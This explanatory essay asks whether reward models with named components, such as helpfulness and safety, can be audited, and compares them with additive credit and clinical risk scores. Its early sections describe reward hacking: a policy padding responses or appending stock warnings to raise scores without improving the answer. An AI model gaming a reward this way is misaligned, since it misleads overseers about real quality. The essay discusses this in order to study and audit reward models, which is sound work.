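# Does making reward components interpretable make reward models auditable?

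## What is a reward model with named components, and what would an audit of it have to show?

A reward model scores a response to a prompt. Developers use the scores to train another model or to choose among its outputs. They need a reward model when no rule determines what a good answer is. A program can check a multiplication, but somebody has to judge whether advice to a worried student is useful and kind. Developers therefore collect human judgements of responses and fit a model to predict those judgements. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as one of several stages in finishing a language model today, alongside imitation of good example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

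Most reward models output a single score with no explanation. Some newer ones first score named qualities, such as helpfulness, safety and verbosity, and combine those scores into a final one. Their designers hope that a person who can read the component scores can also check the model. Whether that person can depends on how the model computes the final score and what checking it would involve.

### From comparisons to a score

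A reward model is trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests a polite apology, an explanation and a new deadline. The other advises the student to say they were busy and let the professor deal with it. A human labeller marks the first as better.

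The reward model gives each response a number r, and the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns the two numbers into a prediction of the labeller's choice:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the polite response scores 2.0 and the curt one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that labellers will prefer the polite response 82% of the time. Training then adjusts the model to make the labellers' recorded choices more probable. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice. If the labeller chose the polite response, the penalty is 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the penalty would be 1.70 and the correction would be larger.

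The formula uses only the difference between scores. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 also give 82%. A score of 2.0 therefore has meaning only in comparison with another score.

Once the reward model is ready, developers use it to train the policy, which is the name for the model that learns to earn high scores. The policy writes responses to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Zeng and colleagues write the goal as maximising

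average reward − β × (distance from the reference model)

The reference model is usually the policy as it stood before this stage, and β sets how strongly training penalizes drifting away from it. The exact solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. With β at 0.5, the gap of 1.5 between the two emails multiplies the odds of the polite one over the curt one by e³, or about 20. Real training only approximates this solution, but the exponential is why small faults in a reward model matter. Anything that raises the score, for whatever reason, becomes more common in the policy's output.

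### One score, or several with names

The usual reward model is a language model with a small extra layer on top. The language model turns the prompt and response into a long list of unnamed numbers, and the extra layer weights and combines them into one score. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward models, lists limited interpretability among the weaknesses of such single-number rewards.

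A reward model with named components has three parts. The feature extractor is a learned network that turns text into numbers, much as in an ordinary reward model. The model then computes several named component scores from those numbers, and a combining layer turns them into one final score. If a response gets 4 for helpfulness, 5 for safety and 3 for verbosity, and the combining layer uses weights of 0.5, 0.4 and −0.1, the final score is 2.0 + 2.0 − 0.3 = 3.7.

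The weights may be fixed, as in this example, or set by a gate, a learned layer that varies them with the prompt. ArmoRM, from Wang, Xiong and colleagues' *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), has 19 components and a gate. Rubric rewards have a similar structure. Somebody writes criteria, a language model grades the response on each, and a rule combines the grades. According to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), developers set the weights on those criteria by hand, learn them from preference data, derive them from correlations among the criteria or adapt them during training.

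Statisticians have a name for models that add up separate parts. An additive model is one whose output is a sum of terms, each depending on one input or a few. *BAM* (2026) gives the standard form:

g(y) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_m(x_m)

Here y is the quantity to predict, g is a fixed transformation such as a logarithm, β₀ is a starting value, and each f gives the amount one input adds or subtracts. A reader can plot each f as a curve and see, for instance, how a risk score rises with age. Credit and clinical risk scores often take this form.

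The restriction to a few inputs per term is essential. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) notes that if a term may use every input, every function counts as additive and may split into terms in many different ways. A reward model with fixed weights is additive in its component scores but not in the words of the response, because each score depends on the whole text.

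### Readable and auditable

A model is interpretable if a person can read its parts, and auditable if an outsider can run tests that could show stated claims about it to be false. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) makes a similar distinction. It defines auditability as the capacity for systematic, independent evaluation against set standards, whether or not the system is transparent or explainable, though it adds that explainability helps an audit.

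A reward model can be interpretable or auditable without being both. A developer might claim that a single-score reward model agrees with human labellers on 85% of comparisons it has never seen. An outsider with access to the model and a fresh set of comparisons can test that claim without understanding how the network works. Anyone can read the line "helpfulness: 4", but an outsider can't refute it until the developer says what would count as a wrong 4. An audit needs what *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) calls a verifiable claim, which is a falsifiable statement that evidence and argument can make more or less likely.

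Researchers sometimes infer the second property from the first without testing it. *ARCANE* (2025) examines whether rubrics that a model learns to write are "compact, legible, and auditable by practitioners". It measures the number of criteria (about 12 per rubric), the length of each (17 or 18 tokens, or word fragments) and how weight is spread among them. It also compares sample rubrics and concludes, "on inspection", that the criteria remain "transparent, auditable, and faithful to human intent". The counts are good evidence that the rubrics are short and clear, but a rubric could do well on all of them and still reward the wrong thing.

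For a reward model with named components, an audit would have to test five separate claims.

- Calculation: the stated components, weights and rule produce the score that the policy actually receives. This fails if an auditor works out 3.7 from the published formula while the training log shows 3.2, because the code also subtracts a length penalty that nobody documented.
- Meaning: each component measures the quality in its name. A helpfulness component fails if it rises with bullet points and a confident tone whether or not the response solves the user's problem. The technical term for what is missing is construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures the quality in its name and not some other quality.
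- Completeness: nothing unnamed drives the score. A component may track helpfulness well and still carry a trace of something else, such as whether the response flatters the user. Flattery then decides the close contests, although no component bears that name. Extra information of this kind is leakage.
- Priorities: the weights express defensible trade-offs. Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a baby, and the gate puts a weight of 0.90 on helpfulness and 0.02 on safety. Both components may be accurate, and the ranking of responses may still be one that no paediatrician would accept.
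- Consequences: training on the score gives the behaviour that the names suggest. This fails if the policy learns to end every response with a stock warning, which lifts the safety score while the advice above it stays as dangerous as before. A policy that earns a higher score without the improvement that the score was meant to track is engaged in reward hacking.

These claims need different evidence. Anyone with the component scores and weights can check the calculation. Checking the consequences requires training a policy on the score and examining what it does. Judging the priorities requires a standard, because measurement can't settle how much helpfulness a given loss of safety is worth. Even the stated weights can be misleading about priorities. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* describes rubrics whose criteria have equal weight but contribute unequally, because the grading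 model puts a wider gap between pass and fail on some criteria than on others.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define an audit of a leading AI developer as including both verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation against relevant standards. The audit is also based on access to information that the developer does not publish. They also warn against "abstraction errors", in which an assessor examines one part of a system in isolation and treats the result as a finding about the whole. An auditor would make this kind of error by checking only a reward model's arithmetic and concluding that the model is sound.

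### The case for names, and the worry about them

Wang and colleagues argue that people cannot see why a single-score reward model rates a response highly, and that this leaves the model open to reward hacking. In their example, if the reward model favours long responses regardless of quality, the policy learns to pad its responses.

Wang and colleagues then ask the reader to imagine a score that is 40% due to helpfulness and 60% due to length. Anyone who saw that breakdown would suspect a bias towards verbosity. If the model were also "steerable", a developer could adjust it to judge on helpfulness alone. For example, a response that scores 10 would get 4 points for helpfulness and 6 for length. An equally helpful response at half the length might get 4 + 3 = 7. Without the length term, both would score 4, so padding would no longer raise the score. They expect that inspecting scores this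 way will let people verify that a reward model judges roughly as a human would, which should make the policies trained on it more reliable.

*Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) proposes rewards built on concepts that people understand, such as helpfulness and correctness. Labelling every concept for every pair of responses would be too expensive, so the method selects the labels likely to be most informative. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* describes rubric rewards as interpretable and less prone to over-optimisation than reward models that judge a response as a whole.

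Named components can show a developer what to fix. If a response scores 10, with 6 points for length and 4 for helpfulness, the developer can see that length supplies 60% of the score, which they couldn't tell from the total alone. But the 4 points may not measure only helpfulness. If the helpfulness component also rewards responses for being long, removing the length component leaves part of the bias in place.

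In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned AI researchers against treating a program's labels as evidence of what it does. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) recounts his critique of these labels, which he called wishful mnemonics. A researcher who labels the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND", McDermott wrote, has begged the question, and would do better to label it "G0034" and see whether anyone can still be convinced that it implements some part of understanding. Mitchell extends the point to benchmarks named after skills, such as reading comprehension, on which a model can do well by exploiting statistical shortcuts in the data. An auditor can apply the same test to a reward model by renaming "helpfulness" as "component 7" and asking what reason remains to think that it measures helpfulness.

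Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, raise a version of this worry about named components. They grant that such models offer more transparency than a single score, but object that "individual dimensions remain opaque at the feature level", meaning that naming a component doesn't make the computation behind it any easier to read. Their alternative re-expresses the network's internal numbers as a very large set of features, only a few of which are active for any one response, and computes the reward as a weighted sum of the active ones. A language model, GPT-4o, names each feature by describing what the passages that activate it have in common. McDermott's test applies to these names, such as "Calculations and programming" for feature 58353, as much as it does to "helpfulness".

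Defenders of named components can cite evidence that McDermott's programmer lacked. The programmer simply chose the name "UNDERSTAND", whereas developers of a model like ArmoRM fit each component to recorded ratings of the quality in question, such as scores from 1 to 5 for honesty or truthfulness. How well the name is supported then depends on how closely the component's scores track such ratings on text outside its training data, and on how well the ratings captured honesty or truthfulness. An outsider with the model, the ratings and some new responses could test both.

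## What can an auditor check in an additive credit or clinical risk score?

The best evidence that people can check a readable model comes from lending, criminal justice and medicine, where additive scores have a long history. The simplest kind is a points system, in which each fact about a person adds or subtracts points and the total corresponds to a risk. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) traces such systems back to a 1928 parole score that added points for being a "ne'er do well" or a recent immigrant. Anyone who reads the list can find those items, which few people would defend today, and object to them.

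### Readable models and explained models

Rudin, a computer scientist, objected to the common practice of explaining a model too complicated for anyone to follow by fitting a second, simpler model that imitates its outputs. Rudin argues that such explanations "must be wrong", because if the simpler model matched the original everywhere, nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches the original in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a reader who can't tell which cases those are has little reason to trust it for any given case.

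An imitation can also predict a model's outputs well but misrepresent how the model produces them. Suppose a model uses only age and criminal history to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both inputs correlate with race in the datasets Rudin has studied, so an imitation that uses race could reproduce many of the predictions. It would then wrongly attribute those predictions to race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it analysed COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts.

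Rudin instead proposes models whose calculations are short or structured enough to read, such as a small set of if-then rules or a sum of separate terms. Such models also make clerical errors easier to catch. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per person, and if clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms will contain a mistake. Rudin shows that three rules using only age, sex and past offences, which a defendant could check in a minute, are about as accurate as COMPAS on data from one Florida county.

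Rudin calls the commonly assumed trade-off between readability and accuracy a myth when the data is structured and the inputs are already meaningful, such as age or number of past arrests. With such data, simple and complex methods often perform about equally after proper data preparation. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the larger gains came from reading the results and correcting the data. She also argues on theoretical grounds that a finite dataset often allows many different models of nearly equal accuracy, and that a larger set of such models is more likely to include a readable one.

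Images and sound don't meet the condition, because a single pixel means nothing on its own. Rudin describes a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of its training photographs and adding up the similarities. A person can see which parts the network matched, but the network has also learned what counts as similar. Reward models have the same problem because their input is raw text.

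### A credit score in ten parts

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO released about 10,000 anonymised applications for home equity credit lines and asked researchers to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Chen, Lin, Rudin and colleagues submitted a readable model instead, described in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018). The model predicts whether a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind on payments within 24 months of opening the account.

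The model starts from 23 features of the applicant's credit record and sorts them into ten groups, called subscales, of one to four features each. One subscale, for example, covers the age of the applicant's accounts. Each subscale produces its own probability of default, and a second layer combines the ten probabilities:

subscale probability: r_k = sigmoid(b_k + sum of f(x) over the features in subscale k)

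final probability: r = sigmoid(b + α₁r₁ + α₂r₂ + … + α₁₀r₁₀)

Each f turns one feature into points, each α is the weight of one subscale, and b and b_k are constants. This structure resembles a reward model with named components and fixed weights, except that each component depends on a few listed numbers.

Each f is a staircase, built from conditions that are either true or false. The external risk estimate, a summary of other risk markers on which a higher number means a safer applicant, has a subscale to itself. An applicant with an estimate of 33 collects 0.782 points for being below 64, 0.748 for being below 71, 0.595 for being below 76 and 0.768 for being below 81. Everyone who has an estimate also gets −1.094. The total is 1.799. Adding up the steps in the same way for other applicants gives the whole curve:

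| External risk estimate | Points |
|---|---|
| 0 to 63 | +1.799 |
| 64 to 70 | +1.017 |
| 71 to 75 | +0.269 |
| 76 to 80 | −0.326 |
| 81 or more | −1.094 |
| No credit bureau record, or no investigation | +1.094 |

Chen and colleagues report that this applicant's 1.799 points become a default risk of 81.9%, but sigmoid(1.799) is 85.8%. The formula in their 2018 paper has no constant inside the subscale. The journal version, *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021), includes one, and a constant of about −0.29 would account for the gap. The discrepancy is harmless, but an auditor who checks the calculation should find faults of this kind, even without access to the code.

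An auditor can check the second layer with the same arithmetic. For a demonstration applicant with a final risk of 95.2%, late payments contribute 1.973 points and the age of accounts 1.947, or 3.920 together. A risk of 95.2% corresponds to a total of about 2.99. Because the subscales can't subtract points, the constant b must be −0.93 or lower.

They can't subtract because the developers required every α to be zero or more. This requirement is part of a monotonicity constraint, which lenders want because it guarantees that the predicted risk moves in only one direction as a given input rises. Without one, Chen and colleagues warn, a model might rate an applicant as riskier for having a longer credit history, which would be hard to justify to the applicant and might break fair-lending rules.

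An auditor can tell from the signs of the coefficients that raising any applicant's external risk estimate never raises the final probability. With most learned models, the auditor can only test many applicants and look for violations. In this model, the applicant loses the points attached to each step as the estimate rises past 64, 71, 76 and 81. None of those points is negative, so the subscale's total can only fall or stay level. The sigmoid preserves order and α is non-negative, so the final probability cannot rise either.

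The guarantee doesn't cover missing values. An applicant with no bureau record gets 1.094 points, slightly more than an applicant whose estimate is between 64 and 70. A lender may have a good reason for that, and an auditor can see the number and ask what the reason is.

The constraint also doesn't show that the required direction is sensible. A credit tutorial in AI Explainability 360, a software toolkit, reproduces FICO's list of required directions, which includes a rule that risk must decrease as the number of accounts that were ever 60 or more days late goes up. Taken literally, this means another late account could never raise an applicant's risk through that feature. Either the feature's description or its direction looks wrong, and a loan officer could notice this without knowing any machine learning.

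Readability did not reduce accuracy on these data. Chen and colleagues divided the applications into ten parts and tested each model on every part in turn, after training it on the other nine. About half of the applicants had defaulted, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

| Model, using the same true-or-false features | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% |
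| XGBoost (a large set of decision trees) | 73.2% |
| Best neural network | 73.1% |
| Random forest | 69.7% |

The additive model's lead over XGBoost means little, since each model's accuracy varied by about two percentage points across the ten tests. More importantly, the stepped features designed for the additive model also improved the other models' accuracy. On the original features, XGBoost reached only 70.9% and the best neural network 69.9%.

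One dataset can't show that this holds for lending in general, but other comparisons have found similar results. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes a benchmark of 20 datasets in which seven additive methods were competitive with five black boxes. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) cites tests in which additive models built from small decision trees performed about as well as XGBoost. There is less evidence on how much monotonicity constraints reduce performance. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025), a study of credit default models, calls the earlier evidence "sparse and fragmented".

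### The asthma term

In the mid-1990s, an American research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and the others treated at home. Neural networks did best. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple additive method. (AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.) But the researchers judged the networks too risky to use on real patients and chose logistic regression.

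*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a system that learned readable rules from data. One rule predicted that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that their death rate fell below the average. Caruana (2017) adds in lecture slides that people with asthma also tend to seek help sooner. If doctors had used the rule to decide whom to send home, they would have withheld the intensive care that had lowered these patients' death rate.

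The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients. But they could not find out what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, for instance, and a network might have learned to predict lower risk for them.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, 46 features and a death rate of 10.86%. They fitted an additive model with one term for each feature and ten for pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for random forests and 0.843 for logistic regression. The asthma term was again negative, and so were the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which researchers on the original project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that early,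 aggressive care also explains these two. AAAS's later *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* suggests that the 1990s neural network had probably learned the chest pain pattern too, without anyone knowing.

An expert can repair the model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't push the predictions up or down overall. The terms add up on a log-odds scale, so one extra point multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. If a doctor moved the asthma term from −0.2 to +0.2, the predicted odds of death for every patient with asthma would rise by about half. The right value has to come from medical judgement, because the data contain little evidence of how these patients would have fared with ordinary care.

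Deleting the asthma column and retraining the model is a less predictable repair. Caruana and colleagues caution that the curves reflect correlations and that adding or removing a feature changes the other curves. After retraining, the curve for a related feature such as wheezing might show part of the same pattern.

The curves also revealed oddities in the records. The heart rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, a range that covers nearly all healthy adults. The researchers checked and found no recorded values there. The database stored a zero for any heart rate that was normal or unmeasured, and 91% of patients had a zero.

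This kind of reading gets harder as models grow. For a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the same method produced more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues discussed only the six largest contributions for each of three patients. Individual terms can also be hard to read. According to *BAM*, the surfaces that standard methods learn for pairs of features are often too jagged for a practitioner to compare with what is known about the subject. *BAM* therefore restricts each surface to a single smooth hill or dip. On six benchmarks, the resulting models were as accurate as ordinary additive models and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted pairs.

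### Searching the curves for treatment effects

Somebody noticed the asthma term because it was surprising. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) describes a systematic way to search for such effects. It starts from the premise that an untreated patient's risk should change smoothly as a blood measurement gets worse. If the curve jumps at a round number, doctors may be starting a treatment there. If it turns downward as the measurement worsens, the sickest patients may be getting care that the moderately sick are not.

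They fitted additive models and tested every curve for jumps and reversals. To detect a jump, they replaced the step with a straight slope and checked whether this made the patients' outcomes less probable under the model. To detect a reversal, they looked for places where the curve changed from rising to falling. They also refitted each model on 100 random resamples of the data, because a few unusual patients can create a false jump.

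In the pneumonia records, which came from 78 hospitals in the late 1980s, patients with a history of asthma had 20% lower odds of death after adjustment for the other recorded factors. The odds were 18% lower for patients with chronic lung disease and more than 30% lower for those with a history of chest pain. Lengerich and colleagues then examined three collections of intensive-care records from a single hospital, with 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospital stays.

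A normal blood serum sodium level is 135 to 145 milliequivalents per litre. In all three collections, the risk of death rose as sodium went above 145, as doctors would expect, but fell from 150. Patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145. This may be because of treatment, since records in the newest collection show that doctors gave more water and electrolytes at the higher levels. Risk also rose and then fell with creatinine, which builds up when the kidneys work poorly. In the newest collection, this risk peaked between 3 and 5 milligrams per decilitre, while the use of continuous blood filtering rose sharply at 3 and again at 6.

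Other irregularities, such as the jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60, became smoother over the decades, though the jump at 80 remained. Lengerich and colleagues think that treating some patients earlier might save lives, but say that only prospective studies could establish this. The treatment records make their explanation plausible but don't rule out other differences between the patients. The finding is useful to an auditor whether or not their explanation is right, because a model that rates a sodium level of 155 as safer than 145 could steer care away from the patients who need it most.

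### What made these checks possible

Most of the inputs were measurements or counts that existed before anyone built a model. A laboratory can retest a blood sample for sodium, and a bank can recount late payments. The auditor still has to look for recording errors, like the zeros for heart rate, but doesn't have to work out what "sodium" represents in a learned network. FICO's external risk estimate is an exception because it is itself a score calculated from other information.

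An auditor can fully inspect a complicated curve, even one learned by a neural network, if it depends on only one or two inputs. In *Development and validation of an interpretable neural network*, Lee, Samad and colleagues (2021) gave each input its own small network to predict deaths after surgery, using records of 59,985 operations. Each network received one number, so a single plot could show everything it did. One plot linked less time under anaesthesia to a higher risk of death, and Lee and colleagues warned readers not to interpret such a pattern as a physiological effect. The model's AUC was 0.921, against 0.912 for logistic regression, but it did worse on average precision, a measure of how well a model picks out rare cases (0.176 against 0.207). Neither difference is reliable, because the test set included only 87 deaths.

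The models also predicted events that someone would later record. If a lender gives 1,000 new applicants a default risk of about 80%, an auditor can wait two years and see whether about 800 of them fell 90 days behind. But the new applicants have to resemble the old ones. FICO's data came from people already screened as likely to default, by a rule FICO didn't publish with the data, so the model's 81.9% may not hold for the general public.

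Comparing the model's predictions with outcomes would not have caught the asthma error. Pneumonia patients with asthma had received the same intensive care in the test set as in the training set, so a model that rated asthma as protective predicted their survival correctly. To recognise the danger, somebody had to see the sign of the asthma term and know how hospitals treat these patients.

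## Why can a score with a readable formula still escape an audit?

Checking the credit and pneumonia models required a visible formula, inputs with known meanings and a clear target. Many additive scores in daily use lack one of these. Even when a score has all three, another model may predict equally well with curves that slope in the opposite direction.

### A score inside the score

FICO's data dictionary, which AI Explainability 360 reproduces in part, defines the credit model's external risk estimate as a "consolidated version of risk markers". The entry doesn't name the markers or explain how they are combined. In *Explainable Machine Learning Models of Consumer Credit Risk* (2023), Davis, Lo and colleagues, one of whom is a FICO employee, compare the estimate to the FICO score that most large American lenders use. They concede in a footnote that the estimate may not be interpretable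 by itself. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, described each of the 23 features as interpretable.

The disagreement matters because the external risk estimate supplies most of the model's accuracy. Davis and colleagues tested a single rule that predicts default for anyone whose estimate is below 72. It was right for 70.7% of borrowers, compared with 74.1% for the two-layer additive model, so all the other features and all ten subscales added 3.4 percentage points. In a student project, *Heloc credits*, Kurzelewski and Radzikowski trained a tree-based model on the same data. Shuffling the external risk estimate among applicants harmed its predictions about nine times as much as shuffling the next most important feature.

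AI Explainability 360 includes an even shorter model, with a test accuracy of 69.7%. It predicts default if the external risk estimate is 75 or lower for applicants with at most 17 satisfactory accounts, or 72 or lower for those with more. Anyone can apply this rule in a few seconds, but it doesn't show why an applicant's estimate is 71 rather than 76. American law requires lenders to be able to disclose up to four key factors that lowered a rejected consumer's credit score. "Your external risk estimate was too low" would accurately describe this model's decision but give the applicant nothing to correct or dispute.

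The estimate also makes the other terms harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues list FICO's published weights for its own score, which include 35% for payment history. If the external risk estimate works in a similar way, a late payment raises an applicant's predicted risk twice, once through the late-payment subscale and once through the estimate. An auditor can see only the first effect, so the points in that subscale may understate how much late payments matter.

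A defender of additive models can reply that the lender should drop this input. Kurzelewski and Radzikowski did so for the explanations they gave to customers, because the estimate didn't show them how to get a loan. They also found that the other features predict the estimate with an average error of 5.5%. With a mean estimate of 72, that is about 4 points, and the additive model's middle steps are only five to seven points wide. A lender who replaced the estimate with a reconstruction from those features would therefore put some applicants on the wrong step. Removing the estimate and refitting the model avoids this problem but reduces accuracy by an amount the lender would have to measure.

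### A simple formula kept private

In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes the electronic record software in many American hospitals, released a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, confirm that the first version was a penalised logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. The penalty keeps the weights small during training. Few additive models are simpler, but this one was proprietary. Even Epic's report on the model's accuracy is available only to people with institutional access.

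Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, based on three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled external tests covering 11 sites and 922,754 patients, and estimated an AUC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). Individual results ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so at the worst hospital the model ranked patients little better than chance. In one study at the University of Michigan, alerts identified a third of the patients who developed sepsis, and only 12% of the patients flagged had it.

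Access to the formula might have helped. Wong and colleagues suspect that the first version performed poorly partly because it used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors usually order antibiotics for sepsis once they suspect an infection, so a warning that depends on the order may come too late. Anyone who read the list of inputs could have raised this problem before a hospital used the model. Defenders of readable models can fairly blame secrecy, rather than additivity, for this failure.

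However, nobody could have worked out the figure of 0.65 from the formula. Researchers needed patient records from many hospitals to calculate it, but they didn't need to see the weights. They could do the same for a much less readable model. Epic's second version, released in 2022, is a large set of decision trees that uses 66 features. Wong and colleagues ran both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, and 3.3% of those visits involved sepsis.

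| | Version 1 (logistic regression) | Version 2 (decision trees) |
|---|---|---|
| AUC across the four systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis, when alerts catch 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The less readable version did better everywhere, and this time Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86 were close to what outsiders found. Some of the improvement may come from local adjustment, since every site had tuned version 2 on its own past patients. Even so, to catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could set it at 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or give its staff far too many alerts, and no one could predict which from the formula alone.

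Results also depend on how the tester counts. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested version 2 without local tuning on 31,951 stays in three hospitals around Boston. They first gave each stay a single score, which was the highest in the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who developed it, and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. Counted this way, the model had an AUC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for every true one.

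They then judged the predictions hour by hour, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. When they also simulated muting the alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do, it fell to 0.53. A vendor could truthfully advertise an AUC of 0.86 for a model whose individual alerts are close to useless. To detect this, an auditor has to know how the hospital uses the score and test it that way.

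### Predicting cost when the aim is need

Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. They acknowledge that this leaves out anyone whose sepsis went untreated. According to Tuttle and colleagues, Epic used this kind of definition to develop version 2. A model trained on records labeled this way learns to predict the sepsis that doctors noticed, and staff in overstretched hospitals may miss cases.

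*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines the best-known case of a mismatched target, a commercial score that American health systems used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The programme was meant for people with the greatest health needs, but the score predicted how much each patient would cost. Sick people tend to need expensive treatment, but cost understates the needs of people who get less treatment than others for the same illness.

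At the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The score therefore underestimated their needs. At the score for automatic enrolment in the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that closing this gap would raise the Black share of enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

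Race was not an input to the score, and the score predicted costs about equally well for both groups. If the developer had built it as an additive model and published every curve, an auditor would have found that diagnoses, prescriptions and past spending added points, and that few hospital visits meant a low total. Each of these patterns would have been correct as a prediction of cost. A person who avoids hospital because they can't take time off work is likely to cost less next year. The error was treating predicted cost as a measure of need, and no term in the sum would have represented that step.

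To find the error, Obermeyer and colleagues needed each patient's race and a separate measure of health, which they took from patients' records. They also trained new models on the same inputs with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

Doctors caught the asthma error because the asthma curve looked wrong to them, but in a cost model that works as intended, all the curves look right. A published formula with past spending at the top might plausibly still have prompted somebody to ask what the model predicted, which would have been a good question.

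### Equally accurate models with different curves

An auditor who has the formula, trusts the inputs and accepts the target may still draw the wrong conclusion from a curve. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) fitted generalised additive models (GAMs) to ten datasets using several training methods. The best four methods differed by less than 0.2 percentage points in average AUC, but their curves sometimes contradicted each other.

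Models predicted which of 6,172 defendants would reoffend, using data from the Florida county where Rudin compared simple rules with COMPAS. Three of the models had AUCs between 0.742 and 0.745, although each model's AUC varied by about 0.015 between runs. Race had no effect in the model from a method that improves the most informative feature at each step, but it had a strong effect in one built from smooth curves (splines). In the spline model, predicted risk also rose steeply with length of stay, while length of stay had no effect in the model from a method that penalises changes in a curve.

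The first of these methods concentrates on a few strong features and ignores any that duplicate their information. If race correlates with postcode, for example, a model can pick up a racial pattern through postcode and leave the race curve flat. The flat curve correctly shows that changing a person's recorded race would not change their score, but it is poor evidence that the scores are free of racial bias. To check for bias, an auditor has to compare the predictions with the outcomes for each group.

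Chang and colleagues compared the method that concentrates on strong features with a version that gives every feature a turn. They measured the average penalty for wrong predictions, which uses the same negative logarithm as reward model training. In the Florida data, the concentrated model's penalty was 0.5% higher overall, 6.5% higher for the only 31 Asian defendants, and 2.3% lower for the 11 Native American defendants. A dataset of 32,561 people, used to predict income, gives somewhat firmer evidence. There the penalty was 5.3% higher overall and 19% higher for the 271 people whose race the census recorded as "other".

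The choice of method also affects which faults in the data an auditor can see. In a set of intensive-care records, somebody had replaced missing values for a measure of how well the lungs supply oxygen with the average, 332. Doctors rarely take this measurement in healthier patients, so the predicted risk of death should drop sharply at 332. Curves built from decision trees showed the drop. The spline smoothed it away and distorted the curve between 300 and 600, so an auditor with only the spline model would have missed the problem.

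Tree-based models have the opposite problem, showing jumps where the true curve is smooth. Chang and colleagues generated artificial outcomes from a smooth blood pressure curve, and the tree-based models still showed an abrupt jump near 225. A jump at a treatment threshold can therefore come from the training method, and an auditor should test for this before attributing the jump to doctors' decisions. Lengerich and colleagues ran such a test on the jumps in their curves.

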